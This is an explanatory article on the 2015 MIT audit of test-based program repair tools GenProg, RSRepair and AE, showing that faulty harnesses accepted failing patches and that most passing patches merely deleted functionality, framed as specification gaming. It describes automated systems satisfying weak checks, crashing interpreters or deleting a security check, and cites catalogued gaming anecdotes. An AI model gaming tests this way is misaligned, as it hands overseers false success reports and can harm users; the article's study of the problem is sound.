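# The 2015 MIT study of automated program repairs that deleted functionality

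## How test-based program repair works, and what its makers reported

Automated program repair is a branch of software engineering that builds tools to fix defects in programs without a programmer writing the fix. In *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) re-examined the patches (changes to a program's source code) produced by three such tools, GenProg, RSRepair and AE. They found that most of the patches failed the tests that were supposed to have validated them, and that about 90% of those that passed amounted to deleting functionality.

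The finding matters to AI safety researchers as a case of specification gaming, satisfying the literal objective without achieving what its designer intended. In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) describe a robot arm meant to stack a red block on a blue one. Its designers rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face, and it learned to flip the red block over. Krakovna and colleagues expect the problem to get harder as systems become more capable, because a better search is more likely to find loopholes in a slightly wrong objective.

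*Specification Gaming Examples*, a catalogue of cases, includes two anecdotes about GenProg, both from a 2013 paper by Westley Weimer, one of GenProg's creators. In one, the test for a sorting program checked only that its output was in order, and GenProg made the program return an empty list. In the other, the test compared the program's output with a file of trusted output, and GenProg deleted the file and made the program print nothing. Qi and colleagues examined far more cases, several hundred patches to large, widely used programs.

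### Generate-and-validate repair

*Leveraging Program Equivalence for Adaptive Program Repair* (Weimer, Fry and Forrest, 2013) uses the term generate-and-validate repair for any method that produces many candidate patches and tests them. Such a tool starts with a defective program and a test suite, the set of inputs and checks used to decide whether a patched program is acceptable. At least one test must be a negative test, which the unpatched program fails and which gives the tool evidence of the defect. The rest are positive tests, which the unpatched program passes and which represent behaviour the repair must preserve.

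The tool then makes a candidate patch, applies it, recompiles the program and runs the tests. If any test fails, the tool keeps searching. If they all pass, it accepts the patch and reports the defect as repaired.

The tests are the only representation of the program's purpose in this loop, and GenProg's creators knew from the start that relying on them could go wrong. *Automatically Finding Patches Using Genetic Programming* (2009), by Weimer, Nguyen and colleagues, uses the example of a small program that computes the greatest common divisor of two numbers but loops forever when the first number is zero. Their negative test supplied 0 and 55 and required the program to print 55 and stop. A variant that deletes the calculation and just prints the second number passes that test. Given 1071 and 1029, the same variant prints 1029 instead of 21, so a positive test with those two numbers rules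 it out. The method therefore depends on having enough positive tests to rule out every such shortcut the search might find.

### GenProg

The MIT researchers focused on the version of GenProg that Le Goues, Dewey-Vogt and colleagues had scaled up to programs with millions of lines of code in *A Systematic Study of Automated Program Repair* (2012). A repair tool's search space is the set of candidate patches it can produce. For programs of that size the space is immense, and most of GenProg's design is meant to shrink it or guide the search through it.

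To find suspect statements, GenProg first runs the test suite on the unpatched program and records which statements each test executes. It gives a weight of 1.0 to statements that only negative tests execute, 0.1 to those that both negative and positive tests execute, and 0 to those that no test executes, which it never edits. GenProg picks statements with higher weights for editing more often, on the reasoning that the defect is most likely to be in code that runs only when the defect appears. Its makers later came to doubt this. In *Current challenges in automatic software repair* (2013), Le Goues, Forrest and Weimer reported that on their largest set of defects it worked better to weight all suspect statements equally, or to favour those that both kinds of test execute.

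GenProg deletes the chosen statement, inserts another statement next to it, or replaces it with another, each with equal probability. It always copies the added statement from elsewhere in the same program, and it never changes only part of a statement. It checks that the copied statement uses only variables available at its destination and that at least one test executes it in its original place.

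The premise is that a program that mishandles a situation in one place often handles it correctly elsewhere. In their 2013 overview, Le Goues and colleagues illustrate this with nullhttpd, a small web server that doesn't check the length a visitor declares for incoming data, which allows an attacker to overflow its memory. Another function in the server contains the missing check, which GenProg can copy to where it is needed.

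To compare candidates, GenProg computes a fitness score from the tests that each patched program passes, counting a negative test twice as heavily as a positive one:

fitness = (positive tests passed) + 2 × (negative tests passed)

Running tests takes most of the computing time, so GenProg scores candidates on all the negative tests but only a random sample of the positive ones. It runs the full suite only on the candidates that do best on the sample.

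The score guides a genetic search, a method modelled on biological evolution. GenProg begins with a population of 40 random patches. In each generation it selects parents, favouring those with high scores, and pairs them off. Each pair produces two offspring. To make each one, GenProg joins the parents' lists of edits end to end and drops each edit with a probability of one half. It then adds one random edit to every parent and offspring. The search stops when a candidate passes the whole suite, or after ten generations or 12 hours. For each defect, Le Goues and colleagues ran ten such searches in parallel from different random starting points.

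The score may not help the search much. A genetic search needs partial successes to build on, but most of the defects in GenProg's benchmark came with only one negative test. The unpatched program already passes every other test, so the score cannot rise gradually as candidate patches get closer to a repair. Qi and colleagues conclude that the genetic search can easily become a random one.

### RSRepair and AE

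A separate group, Qi, Mao and colleagues, had already tested that suspicion in 2014. They built RSRepair, which uses GenProg's testing infrastructure but replaces the genetic search with a purely random one. They ran it on 24 defects in seven programs. For 23 of the defects, RSRepair needed fewer candidate patches and fewer test runs than GenProg.

AE, the tool that Weimer, Fry and Forrest introduced in 2013, removes chance altogether. It works through every patch that consists of one deletion or one insertion, most suspect locations first. A replacement counts as two edits, a deletion and an insertion, so the standard setting leaves it out. Its designers had looked at more than 500,000 program variants from earlier GenProg runs and found that, for a given defect, 99% of the variants on average were redundant as far as the tests could show. AE saves that effort by skipping any patch that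 it judges equivalent to one it has already tried. It does so in three situations:

- the same statement occurs several times in the program, so that inserting one copy or another makes no difference;
- the inserted statement sets a variable that no later code reads;
- the inserted statement could move past its neighbours without changing what the program does.

These rules cut the number of single-edit candidates by 88%. AE also starts with the test that has failed most often so far and drops a candidate at its first failure. On the 45 defects for which both tools reported a repair, Weimer and colleagues put computing costs at $4.40 for AE and $14.78 for GenProg. All of these changes are meant to make the search faster. AE still accepts a patch when it passes every test, as GenProg does.

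### The benchmark and the reported successes

The defects for all three tools came from one benchmark, which Le Goues and colleagues assembled for the 2012 paper. They looked for open-source projects with at least 50,000 lines of C code, ten usable tests and 300 stored versions. In each project, they ran the most recent test suite on older versions and searched for pairs in which the later version passed tests that the earlier one failed. They counted each such pair as a defect, with the tests that only the later version passed as its negative tests and the tests that both versions passed as its positive tests.

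This procedure cannot distinguish bug fixes from deliberate changes to a program's behavior. Qi and colleagues later checked the projects' change logs and judged that 36 of the 105 cases were deliberate changes. For simplicity, they still called all 105 "defects".

| Program | Purpose | Test cases | Defects | Repairs reported for GenProg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fbc | BASIC compiler | 773 | 3 | 1 |
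| gmp | high-precision arithmetic | 146 | 2 | 1 |
| gzip | data compression | 12 | 5 | 1 |
| libtiff | image processing | 78 | 24 | 17 |
| lighttpd | web server | 295 | 9 | 5 |
| php | web programming language | 8,471 | 44 | 28 |
| python | general programming language | 355 | 11 | 1 |
| wireshark | network traffic analysis | 63 | 7 | 1 |
| Total | | 10,193 | 105 | 55 |

Of GenProg's 55 reported repairs, 45 were in libtiff and php. The experiment ran on rented Amazon servers, and a successful search took 96 minutes on average. The total cost was $403, including failed attempts, or $7.32 for each reported repair, which the paper's subtitle rounds up to $8. For comparison, Le Goues and colleagues cited a backup company that had paid outside programmers an average of $17 for each non-trivial fix. The judges of the 2012 Humies, an annual competition for evolutionary computing that rivals human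 work, gave the result a bronze award, according to SIGEVO's *Scalable Human Competitive Software Repair* (2012).

In the 2012 paper, the researchers reported that they obtained 318 distinct patches when they let every search run to its end, and that they had not inspected all of them by hand. They left a study of patch quality to future work and wrote that developers would have to inspect and validate the tool's patches.

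RSRepair's makers reported that it repaired all 24 defects they tested it on. They had taken these from the 55 that GenProg had reportedly already repaired, so the result is weak evidence of how often random search would succeed on an unselected defect. The usual figure for AE is 54 repairs out of 105 defects. Weimer and colleagues give 53 in their paper, but the archive of results contains patches for 54, and Qi and colleagues worked from the archive.

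### Test cases, test scripts and the test harness

All of these figures depend on several pieces of software, written by two different groups. A test case is the smallest unit that can pass or fail by itself, such as an image file and a check on what the program does with it. The test cases came from the open-source projects, whose developers maintain them to catch changes that break something that used to work.

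A test script is a program that runs a test case and signals whether it passed. The php developers' script is a php program. Qi and colleagues understood from correspondence with Le Goues that libtiff's developers, not the GenProg team, wrote the libtiff scripts.

GenProg's test harness is a C program that puts the patched version in place, starts the test script and uses the script's signal to determine whether the candidate has passed. GenProg itself receives only that pass-or-fail result and never checks the output of the program under repair. The same is true of RSRepair, which runs on the same infrastructure.

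### Plausible patches and correct patches

Qi and colleagues call a patch plausible if the patched program gives the correct output on every input in the test suite. A correct patch removes the defect, whether or not the tests would show it. Generate-and-validate repair guarantees only that a patch is plausible, because the tool can check patches only against the test suite.

An invented example shows how far apart the two can be. A shop accepts coupons, but its rules say that a coupon worth more than the purchase has no effect. Its program contains this function:

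```c
int price(int amount, int coupon) {
    if (coupon > 0)
        amount = amount - coupon;
    return amount;
}
```

The negative test is a purchase of 10 with a coupon of 15. It should cost 10, but the function returns −5. The suite's one positive test is a purchase of 10 with no coupon, for which the function correctly returns 10.

Only the negative test executes the subtraction, so GenProg would give that line the full weight of 1.0, and one edit in three at that line would be a deletion. With the subtraction deleted, the function returns 10 in both tests, so the patch is plausible. But the shop no longer honours any coupon, and a purchase of 10 with a coupon of 4 costs 10 when it should cost 6. A correct patch would change the condition to `coupon <= amount`. GenProg cannot rewrite a condition, so it could reach the same result only by copying a suitable statement from elsewhere in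 the program, if there is one. Even if GenProg found both patches, it would give each the same fitness score of 3, the maximum, compared with 1 for the unpatched function.

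## How faulty acceptance checks let failing patches through

Unlike the patch in the coupon example, most of the patches that GenProg, RSRepair and AE had accepted did not even pass the tests. Qi and colleagues discovered this by repeating the validation. They applied each patch, recompiled the program, ran it on the original test inputs and compared its output with the correct output. This part of the audit required no new tests or opinion about what makes a good repair.

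GenProg's archive held 414 patches from ten runs per defect. RSRepair's makers had reported patches from 100 runs per defect, and Qi and colleagues examined the first five. AE's archive held one patch for each defect it had reportedly repaired.

| Tool | Patches examined | Plausible patches | Defects reported as repaired | Defects with a plausible patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 414 | 110 | 55 | 18 |
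| RSRepair | 120 | 44 | 24 | 10 |
| AE | 54 | 27 | 54 | 27 |

Of the 588 patches, 181 (31%) were plausible. RSRepair's figure of 10 defects is a minimum, because the patches that nobody re-examined might include plausible ones for some of the other 14 defects.

The audit was possible only because all three teams had published their patches and GenProg's team had also published its testing software. Qi and colleagues also wanted to examine PAR, another prominent generate-and-validate tool, but could not get its patches despite repeated requests to its makers.

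### Weak proxies

Qi and colleagues traced the implausible patches to what they call weak proxies, acceptance checks that test something easier to check than correct output. The usual proxy was the exit code, a number a program returns to the operating system when it ends. By convention, 0 means the program finished without an error, but it may still have produced the wrong output, or none.

The main faults affected php and libtiff, two of the eight programs in the benchmark. These two accounted for 322 of GenProg's 414 patches, and only 47 of the 322 (15%) were plausible. In the other six programs, 63 of 92 patches (68%) were plausible.

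### The php fault

The php program is an interpreter that runs scripts written in the php language. Its developers wrote their test script in php too, so the script needs an interpreter to run. GenProg's test harness used the patched interpreter instead of a standard copy. The patched php therefore ran both each test case and the script that was supposed to check it, so a patch that damaged the interpreter could also disable the check.

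The harness also misread the way the script ended. The relevant lines of its C code amount to this:

```c
int res = system(buffer) >> 8;
if (res == 0) { /* count the test as passed */ }
```

Here `buffer` holds the command that starts the test script, and `system` runs the command and returns a 16-bit status. On Unix systems, the upper 8 bits of the status hold the exit code. The lower 8 bits show whether the operating system killed the program, for instance because of a segmentation fault, a crash caused by an invalid memory access. The `>> 8` operation discards the lower 8 bits, which hold the only record of the crash.

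| How the test script ends | Status | After the shift | Harness's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| The test case passes and the script exits with code 0 | 0 | 0 | pass |
| The test case fails and the script exits with code 1 | 256 | 1 | fail |
| The patched php crashes with a segmentation fault (signal 11) | 11 | 0 | pass |
| The patched php makes the script exit with code 0 although the test case fails | 0 | 0 | pass |

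Of the 167 patches behind GenProg's 28 reported php repairs, 138 were implausible. The 29 plausible ones covered just five defects. (Qi and colleagues also give the number of php patches as 196, but their other figures add up only with 167.)

GenProg did have a safeguard against badly configured tests. In a 2013 keynote address, *Advances in Automated Program Repair and a Call to Arms*, Weimer described a "sanity check" that GenProg runs before it starts searching, to confirm that the unpatched program compiles, passes the positive tests and fails the negative ones. This check could not expose the php fault, because an unpatched interpreter runs the test script properly and the test results are wrong only after a patch has broken something.

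### The libtiff fault

libtiff is a collection of code and tools for handling images in the TIFF format. Each of its 78 test cases has its own script, which runs one or more of the tools. In 73 of the 78, the script checks only that the tools return exit code 0. A tool that writes a damaged image passes, as long as it ends normally. As a result, GenProg accepted 137 implausible libtiff patches out of 155.

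The libtiff scripts never checked the images, whereas in php the patched program could interfere with the check. GenProg's team apparently inherited the first fault from libtiff's developers, but the php fault came from the interaction between the team's own harness and the php developers' script. Tests in large open-source projects can be even odder. Weimer mentions one that passes if the date is earlier than 31 December 2012, and another that compares files' modification times with values a developer had typed in.

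For their later experiments, Qi and colleagues changed the 73 libtiff scripts to compare the image, or data about it such as its dimensions, with the correct result. The new scripts did not check every part of the output, but in practice they rejected every patch that produced incorrect output.

### How much the two faults explain

Together, the two faults let through 275 of GenProg's 304 implausible patches, or 90%. A test script for gmp, the arithmetic library, also failed to check part of the output, but both gmp patches were plausible anyway.

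The other two tools show the same pattern. Of the 75 RSRepair patches for libtiff that Qi and colleagues examined, 70 were implausible, compared with only six for all the other programs combined. All 27 of AE's implausible patches were for libtiff (12 of 17 patches) or php (15 of 22), and its 15 patches for other programs were all plausible.

RSRepair used GenProg's testing infrastructure, and AE's was derived from it, so the same faults affected all three systems. Their results are therefore not independent evidence that automated repair fails its own tests. The results also do not show that the search methods were at fault, because each search stopped when the harness reported success.

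The faulty checks undermine the earlier comparisons of speed and cost. The evaluations comparing RSRepair and AE with GenProg counted any accepted patch as a success, so for many defects they partly measured how quickly each tool could find a patch that satisfied a faulty check.

### What the ManyBugs benchmark corrected

GenProg's developers and several other researchers later published a larger benchmark, ManyBugs, with 185 defects in nine C programs. *ManyBugs and IntroClass Benchmarks for Automated Repair of C Programs* (Le Goues, Holtschulte and colleagues, 2015) describes the benchmark and reports how GenProg and AE perform on it. When Qi and colleagues submitted their paper, they understood that the benchmark's developers knew about the errors and were working on them.

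Fan Long, who co-wrote the audit, explains in a 2018 doctoral thesis, *Automatic Patch Generation via Learning from Successful Human Patches*, that the ManyBugs harness no longer discards the lower 8 bits of the status, so a crash now counts as a failure. AE's harness had already stopped discarding them. On the 44 php defects that the old and new benchmarks share, the number that GenProg reportedly repaired fell from 28 to 20. That is still four times the number for which the audit found a plausible patch in the 2012 results.

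The other faults remained. ManyBugs still used the patched php to run the php tests, and its libtiff scripts still checked only for exit code 0. Long illustrates the consequence with a complete program that the benchmark accepts as a correct implementation of both php and libtiff:

```c
int main() { return 0; }
```

This program does nothing and exits with code 0. When a libtiff script runs it in place of an image tool, the script records a pass because the exit code is 0. The php harness starts the program to run the test script, and it records a pass for the same reason, even though the test script never runs. Keeping only the lower 8 bits of the exit status makes no difference, because all 16 bits are zero.

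GenProg's project page, *Evolutionary Program Repair*, still reported the original figure of 55 repairs out of 105 in April 2025, after the audit. That year, GenProg's creators also published *The Evolution of Automated Software Repair* (Le Goues, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), a retrospective on a different GenProg article from 2012. They discuss how a patch can pass every test and still be wrong, but they don't discuss the patches that failed the tests and were accepted anyway.

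### GenProg in the list of specification gaming examples

Victoria Krakovna, lead author on *Specification gaming*, compiled the catalogue *Specification Gaming Examples* from several older lists and invited readers to submit more cases. *Specification gaming examples in AI*, the post introducing the catalogue, restricts the term "specification gaming" to behaviour that is clearly a hack and not just a poor solution.

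An April 2024 copy of the list has two entries under "Program repair", the GenProg stories about the sorting program and the deleted file. The list cites Weimer's 2013 keynote and *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of anecdotes by Lehman and colleagues. Neither entry comes from the MIT audit or concerns php or libtiff. The sorting story can be confused with the audit because Weimer attributes the test to MIT Lincoln Labs, which is a separate laboratory from the one where Qi and colleagues worked.

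The two stories are less well documented than the audit. Weimer gives each a single slide, with no code and no number of runs. He presents the file deletion as part of the repair, but in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, one candidate deleted all the target files when it ran, and the check then gave perfect scores to that candidate and all the others. That paper does not name GenProg in this case and cites a different source for it than for the sorting story, so the two versions may describe separate events.

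Weimer had also described the php fault in a keynote two years before the audit. He said that GenProg's harness and php's had sometimes handled the bit shifting differently, and that GenProg's "fix" was a version of php that always crashed. He presented this as a lesson about connecting a repair tool to an existing test suite, and asked who would be responsible for such a mistake at a company. His slides don't include how many of the 28 reported php repairs depended on the fault, a number the audit later supplied.

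### How the stories compare with the php fault

The sorting story resembles the libtiff fault. The sorting check looked at whether the output was in order, and the libtiff check looked at whether the program ended normally, but incorrect output can pass either check. The deleted file is closer to the php fault, because in both cases the patched program could affect the check. One candidate deleted the file that the check needed for its comparison, and a broken php interpreter could not properly run the script that would have reported the failure.

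The remedies differ as well. Weimer notes that more tests led to a better repair of the sorting program. A single test that requires 3, 1, 2 to come out as 1, 2, 3 is enough to rule out the empty list. More tests would not have solved the php problem, because the old harness would have counted each one as a pass if a patch made the interpreter crash whenever it started. The harness had to change so that it ran the test script on an unpatched php and read the whole status.

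The php patches fit the definition of specification gaming, though one could object that they result from an ordinary programming error. The designers wanted php to pass its tests, but GenProg optimized for what its harness computed, and the harness rewarded a zero in the upper 8 bits of a number. A patch that crashes the interpreter satisfies this literal objective and defeats its purpose.

The error also mattered far more because of the search than it would have in ordinary development. Human programmers seldom submit a patch that stops the interpreter from working, and would probably notice if they did. GenProg tries large numbers of random edits and keeps whatever scores well. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* makes the same point about GenProg, noting that people write tests with human programmers in mind, while exploiting a loophole is often simpler for an evolutionary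 search than achieving the intended result.

Lehman and colleagues add that, in all the program-repair cases they describe, changing the score or forbidding certain behaviour eventually led to properly repaired programs. The php tests, however, were only partly corrected. In the versions behind GenProg's 55 reported repairs, a program that always crashed could pass, and so could one that did nothing. In the ManyBugs versions, a program that always crashes fails, but one that does nothing can still pass. In the 2013 keynote, Weimer proposed that anyone who writes tests for a repair tool should ask whether an empty program, an infinite loop or a program that always crashes could pass them.

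## Why patches that passed the tests deleted functionality

After setting aside the 407 patches that failed the tests, Qi and colleagues studied the remaining 181 plausible patches by hand to see what each did. They classed a patch as a functionality deletion if it had the same effect as removing one statement or block of code, or as inserting one `return` or `exit`, which ends a function or the whole program early. By this definition, 163 of the 181 (90%) deleted functionality.

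| Tool | Plausible patches | Functionality deletions | Correct patches | Defects with a correct patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 110 | 104 | 5 | 2 |
| RSRepair | 44 | 37 | 4 | 2 |
| AE | 27 | 22 | 3 | 3 |

The 90% figure covers only plausible patches. Qi and colleagues did not classify the other 407, so the share among all 588 could be from 28% to 97%. Counting patches also gives extra weight to defects for which a tool found similar patches in repeated runs. The researchers therefore also counted by defect in the slides for their conference talk, *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness of Generate-And-Validate Patch Generation System* (2015). Every plausible patch was a deletion for 14 of GenProg's 18 defects, 8 of RSRepair's 10 and 22 of AE's 27.

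Many of the deletions were hard to recognise. GenProg's patches often contain several edits that together amount to one deletion, and the tool writes them in an expanded, hard-to-read form of the source code. AE has rules for skipping equivalent patches, but they detect only simple cases. Its developers had not noticed the pattern of deletions either.

### The correct patches

Only 12 of the 181 plausible patches were correct, and they fixed just three different defects. Qi and colleagues backed each judgment that a patch was incorrect with a test that the patched program failed. The patches they judged correct all had the same effect as the project developers' own changes.

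Both of GenProg's correct repairs deleted code that the developers had also deleted. In php, it was an obsolete check on the length of a text comparison. In python, it was code for two-digit years that read 68 as 2068 and 69 as 1969. The python code worked properly, and the developers removed it on purpose. The benchmark's procedure for finding defects picked up the removal because a test changed from failing to passing.

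The python case, one of GenProg's two correct repairs, is among the 36 of the 105 benchmark defects that were deliberate changes, so at most one of the two repairs fixed a bug. Some other benchmark entries were minor. For example, three of the seven wireshark defects existed because a developer had left a debugging setting on.

RSRepair correctly repaired the same two defects as GenProg. AE repaired those two and a third, in which php misread some web addresses that contained a question mark. AE fixed the third defect by copying an existing block of code to the place where it was missing, which is how GenProg's designers had hoped repairs would work. This was the only correct repair in the audit that added code.

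### How a deletion passes the tests

Most of the incorrect deletions follow the pattern of the coupon example. One negative test exercises a defective feature, and no positive test depends on that feature. Removing the feature also removes the faulty behaviour, so the negative test passes and no other test fails.

GenProg favors editing statements that only negative tests execute, which makes it more likely that a patch will pass the tests by deleting functionality. Deleting such a statement cannot change the result of a positive test, because no positive test executes it.

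Qi and colleagues call a test suite weak if it leaves much of a program's functionality untested. They think such a suite can still be adequate for human programmers, who know what a feature is for and would not remove it to make a test pass.

GenProg's makers had asked why the tool found simple patches for defects that people had repaired with complex ones. Qi and colleagues answer that the simple patches did not repair the defects, which needed the complex ones. They offer a similar explanation for a 2012 experiment by Fry, Landau and Weimer, in which programmers maintained GenProg's patches as accurately as human-written ones and with less effort. That result is less surprising if most of the patches had only removed code.

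### An overflow check in libtiff

One of the libtiff defects shows how much damage a deletion can do. A TIFF image file states how many values a block of data contains and how many bytes each value takes up. libtiff multiplies the two numbers to get the block's size. If an attacker states a huge count, the result does not fit into 32 bits and wraps around to a small number, so libtiff has a check to catch this. In one version, the developers had written the check the wrong way round. In simplified form:

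```c
total = count * width;
if (count / width != total)   /* faulty check */
    goto bad;                 /* reject the image */
```

The developers' fix was to compare `total / width` with `count`.

A harmless image with a count of 10 and a width of 4 has a total of 40. The faulty check divides 10 by 4, which gives 2 because C drops the remainder when dividing whole numbers. It rejects the image because 2 doesn't equal 40. The corrected check divides 40 by 4 and accepts the image because the result matches the count of 10.

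A malicious image might have a count of 2³⁰ + 1, or 1,073,741,825, and the same width. The true total is 2³² + 4, but a 32-bit number keeps only the 4. The corrected check divides 4 by 4, gets 1 instead of 1,073,741,825, and rejects the image. The faulty check also rejects it, because 268,435,456 does not equal 4.

| Image | Faulty check | Developers' fix | Check deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless (count 10, width 4) | rejects | accepts | accepts |
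| Malicious (count 2³⁰ + 1, width 4) | rejects | rejects | accepts |

All the plausible patches from GenProg and AE removed the comparison or the entire condition around it. They passed because the test suite contained no image that triggered an overflow. According to Long, the patches reopened CVE-2006-2025, a vulnerability from an earlier version of libtiff that lets a remote attacker run code of their choice. An attack image already in circulation revealed the vulnerability in the patched program. The defective program had rejected valid images, but in this example it also blocked the attack, so the patches left users worse off than the original bug did.

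The patches for a defect in fbc, the BASIC compiler, had a similar effect because they removed an overcautious check that was preventing a buffer overflow.

### Other damage, and some benefits

Version 1.3 of gzip hangs when it tries to unpack a certain malformed archive. All but one of GenProg's patches for this defect prevented the hang only under a special memory setting that is on in gzip's test suite but off in normal use. The remaining patch prevented the hang in normal use, but it left gzip unable to unpack ordinary archives, which no test checked.

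In php, the `fstat` function returns information about an open file or other stream of data. It corrupted php's memory when a program had defined its own type of stream. The patches from GenProg and AE made `fstat` do nothing for such streams.

Qi and colleagues found the same pattern in patches from the original GenProg of 2009. Of the 11 patches its makers had described, nine were incorrect and nine deleted functionality. The two correct patches were for demonstration programs of less than 30 lines. GenProg's makers later used the web server nullhttpd to illustrate how a missing check could be copied into place, but the patch for nullhttpd stopped the server from recognising POST requests, which browsers use to submit forms, so it answered every such request with an error. Another patch made the search tool `look` quit immediately without printing anything, and it passed because the correct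 output in every test was empty.

Weak tests also let through wrong patches that deleted nothing. A later version of gzip mishandled a command to read one input from a named file and the next from standard input, the data another program passes to it. With AE's patch, gzip read the named file twice, so inputs containing "hello" and "world" produced "hellohello". The test suite had a test for this feature, but it used the same data for both inputs, so the patch passed.

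Some of the incorrect deletions had benefits. The web server lighttpd refused to start if its configuration file contained an unknown setting, and the patches removed this check so it could start anyway. Other patches dealt with memory errors by never releasing the memory involved. This wastes memory but can postpone a crash, perhaps indefinitely. Qi and colleagues note that human programmers often do the same.

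### Rerunning GenProg with better tests

To find out whether weak tests were the only problem, Qi and colleagues checked whether stronger tests would lead GenProg to correct patches. They repaired the php harness and the libtiff and gmp test scripts, and added tests that exposed every plausible but incorrect GenProg patch. Then they repeated each run that had produced an incorrect patch, using the same defect and random starting point.

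GenProg produced 13 new patches, for one defect in libtiff and one in lighttpd. All 13 passed the improved tests but were incorrect. The researchers wrote two more tests to rule them out and ran GenProg again, and it produced no patches.

Adding tests can only shrink the set of patches that a tool accepts. To produce a correct patch, the tool must also be able to express one and find it in the time available. Qi and colleagues suggest that GenProg may have failed on either count.

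The main evidence that GenProg's search space lacks correct patches is a comparison with SPR, a repair system that Long and Rinard built at MIT. SPR can write new conditions for `if` statements. It works out which way a branch would have to go in each test for the program to pass, then looks for a condition that sends it that way. Its search space contains correct patches for 20 of the 105 defects, and only three of those patches are also in GenProg's search space. In the libtiff check, for example, the developers' fix rewrites part of a condition, which GenProg can't do because it can only delete or copy whole statements.

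Qi and colleagues also cite a study of more than 7,000 changes programmers made to six open-source projects. Only 3% to 17% of the changes could have been assembled entirely from lines already in the program. This casts doubt on GenProg's premise that the code for a repair usually exists elsewhere in the same program.

Alternatively, GenProg's search may have been too inefficient to find the correct patches it could have made. Its fitness score offers little guidance when only one test is negative, because a patch that gets halfway to a repair scores no higher than the unpatched program. The php defect with the question marks supports this explanation. AE repaired it with a single insertion, a kind of edit GenProg can also make, but GenProg found no patch in ten runs.

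GenProg's search space seems to have been the greater obstacle, since it did not contain 17 of SPR's 20 correct patches. But a defect can have many correct repairs, and nobody checked every patch in the space, so it may contain correct patches that differ from SPR's and the developers'.

### Systems that use more than the tests

Weak tests still accept incorrect patches when the search space is larger. According to the conference slides, SPR found plausible patches for 41 defects but correct ones for only 11. Long and Rinard's next system, Prophet, tries to close this gap with information from outside the test suite. It learns which features successful patches tend to have from a large collection of past human patches, then tries the candidates that best match those features first. In the slides, Prophet found plausible patches for 42 defects and correct ones for 15. Long reported 18 correct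 repairs in his 2018 thesis.

ClearView, an earlier system that Rinard helped develop, gets its extra information by observing normal runs of the program and recording conditions that always hold, such as a variable never being negative. When an attack violates one of these conditions, ClearView tries patches that enforce it and keeps one that stops the attack without disrupting the program. It applies the patches while the program is running and doesn't need the source code or the correct output for the malicious input.

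To evaluate ClearView, a hostile team of testers attacked ten vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser. Qi and colleagues report that ClearView patched seven during the exercise and two more afterwards, once its developers had changed a setting and given it more normal behaviour to learn from. They judged at least four of the nine patches correct. All nine patched versions of Firefox also correctly displayed 57 harmless web pages that were new to ClearView.

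Three of the ClearView patches skip part of a function, much as GenProg's do, but only when a specific condition shows that something is wrong. GenProg's libtiff patch removed the check for every image. ClearView also had an easier task in one respect, because it only had to keep the program running safely, without having to produce the correct output for an attack.

### The dispute over GenProg's record

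In December 2019, Le Goues, Pradel and Roychoudhury published an overview of automated program repair in the computing magazine *Communications of the ACM*. Martin Rinard, the senior researcher on the audit, objected in a letter printed the following April, *Adding More Color to Patch Picture* (Rinard 2020). He complained that the overview highlighted systems built by two of its authors, including GenProg, but left out figures on how well they worked. He wrote that GenProg fixes two bugs, not 55, and that only 69 of the 105 supposed bugs are real. He added that GenProg's makers had known of the audit's results since autumn 2014 and had still not corrected their websites.

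Rinard's figure of two is generous, since it includes python's deliberate removal of two-digit years. He also had a stake in the matter, as one of the two developers of Prophet, which he describes in the letter as the state of the art on this benchmark. The 2015 audit also recommends approaches represented by Prophet, ClearView and other systems from his group. He does acknowledge Prophet's limits, however. He reports that it repairs 18 of the 69 defects correctly, but for another 21 it produces wrong patches that pass the tests, so developers have to sort the correct patches from the wrong ones.

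This conflict of interest matters less for the audit's main findings than it might, because the researchers published their analyses and the tests that expose the incorrect patches. They also thank Westley Weimer, one of GenProg's creators, for commenting on an earlier draft.

The magazine printed no author reply alongside the letter. On its publications list, Le Goues's research group, squaresLab, still lists the 2012 paper with "55 out of 105 bugs" in the title. The group asks readers to use the newer ManyBugs dataset for future experiments, in a note that gives no reason.

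Le Goues and colleagues came closest to replying in a 2025 retrospective, which does not discuss the MIT study by name. They argue that researchers now judge patches too strictly when they require a match with the developers' own repair. As an example, they describe a GenProg patch for openldap, a directory server, that removed a faulty loop and so limited certain numeric tags to 127. The developers' repair did not impose this limit, but openldap defines only 30 tags, so the two versions behave identically in practice.

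This objection is weak against the audit because each patch the audit called incorrect fails a specific test. The audit did not reject patches merely for differing from the developers' version.

Le Goues and colleagues also argue that deleting functionality can be acceptable, such as when a vulnerability is severe and no human is available to repair it. In a 2012 experiment, they had GenProg patch a vulnerability in php's text-replacement function on a simulated web server. The patch stopped the function from replacing single characters, but when they replayed 12,000 past php requests, the share of responses that changed was not statistically different from zero. A deletion like this gives up a rarely used feature for security, whereas the libtiff patches accepted more images but let an attacker in.

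## Kali, the system that only deletes, and later tests of the finding

If most plausible patches amount to deletions, a tool that can only delete should do about as well as GenProg, RSRepair and AE. Qi and colleagues built such a tool, called Kali, and ran it on the same 105 defects. It found plausible patches for 27 of them and correct patches for three, at least as many of each as any of the other tools.

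### How Kali searches

Kali picks an existing statement and makes one of three edits:

- **Force a branch.** If the statement is an `if`, Kali makes its condition always true or always false, so the program always takes the same path.
- **Insert a return.** Kali puts a `return` in front of the statement. If the function returns a whole number, Kali tries one patch that returns 0 and another that returns −1. If it returns a pointer (a memory address), Kali returns the empty pointer, NULL.
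- **Remove the statement.** Kali deletes the statement and any others nested inside it.

To choose where to edit, Kali runs the tests on the unpatched program and records when each statement last ran, using a counter that rises as the program executes. Qi and colleagues define three scores for each statement s:

a(s) = number of negative tests that execute s

b(s) = number of positive tests that do not execute s

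c(s) = sum, over the negative tests, of the counter's value when s last ran

Kali ranks statements by a, breaks ties with b, and breaks any remaining ties with c. Higher is better for all three.

Suppose the coupon program has one negative test, a purchase of 10 with a coupon of 15, and three positive tests without coupons. In the negative test, the function's three statements run when the counter is at 7, 8 and 9.

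| Statement | a | b | c | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `if (coupon > 0)` | 1 | 0 | 7 | 3 |
| `amount = amount - coupon;` | 1 | 3 | 8 | 1 |
| `return amount;` | 1 | 0 | 9 | 2 |

The subtraction ranks first because no positive test executes it. The other two statements have the same values of a and b, and the `return` ranks higher because it runs later.

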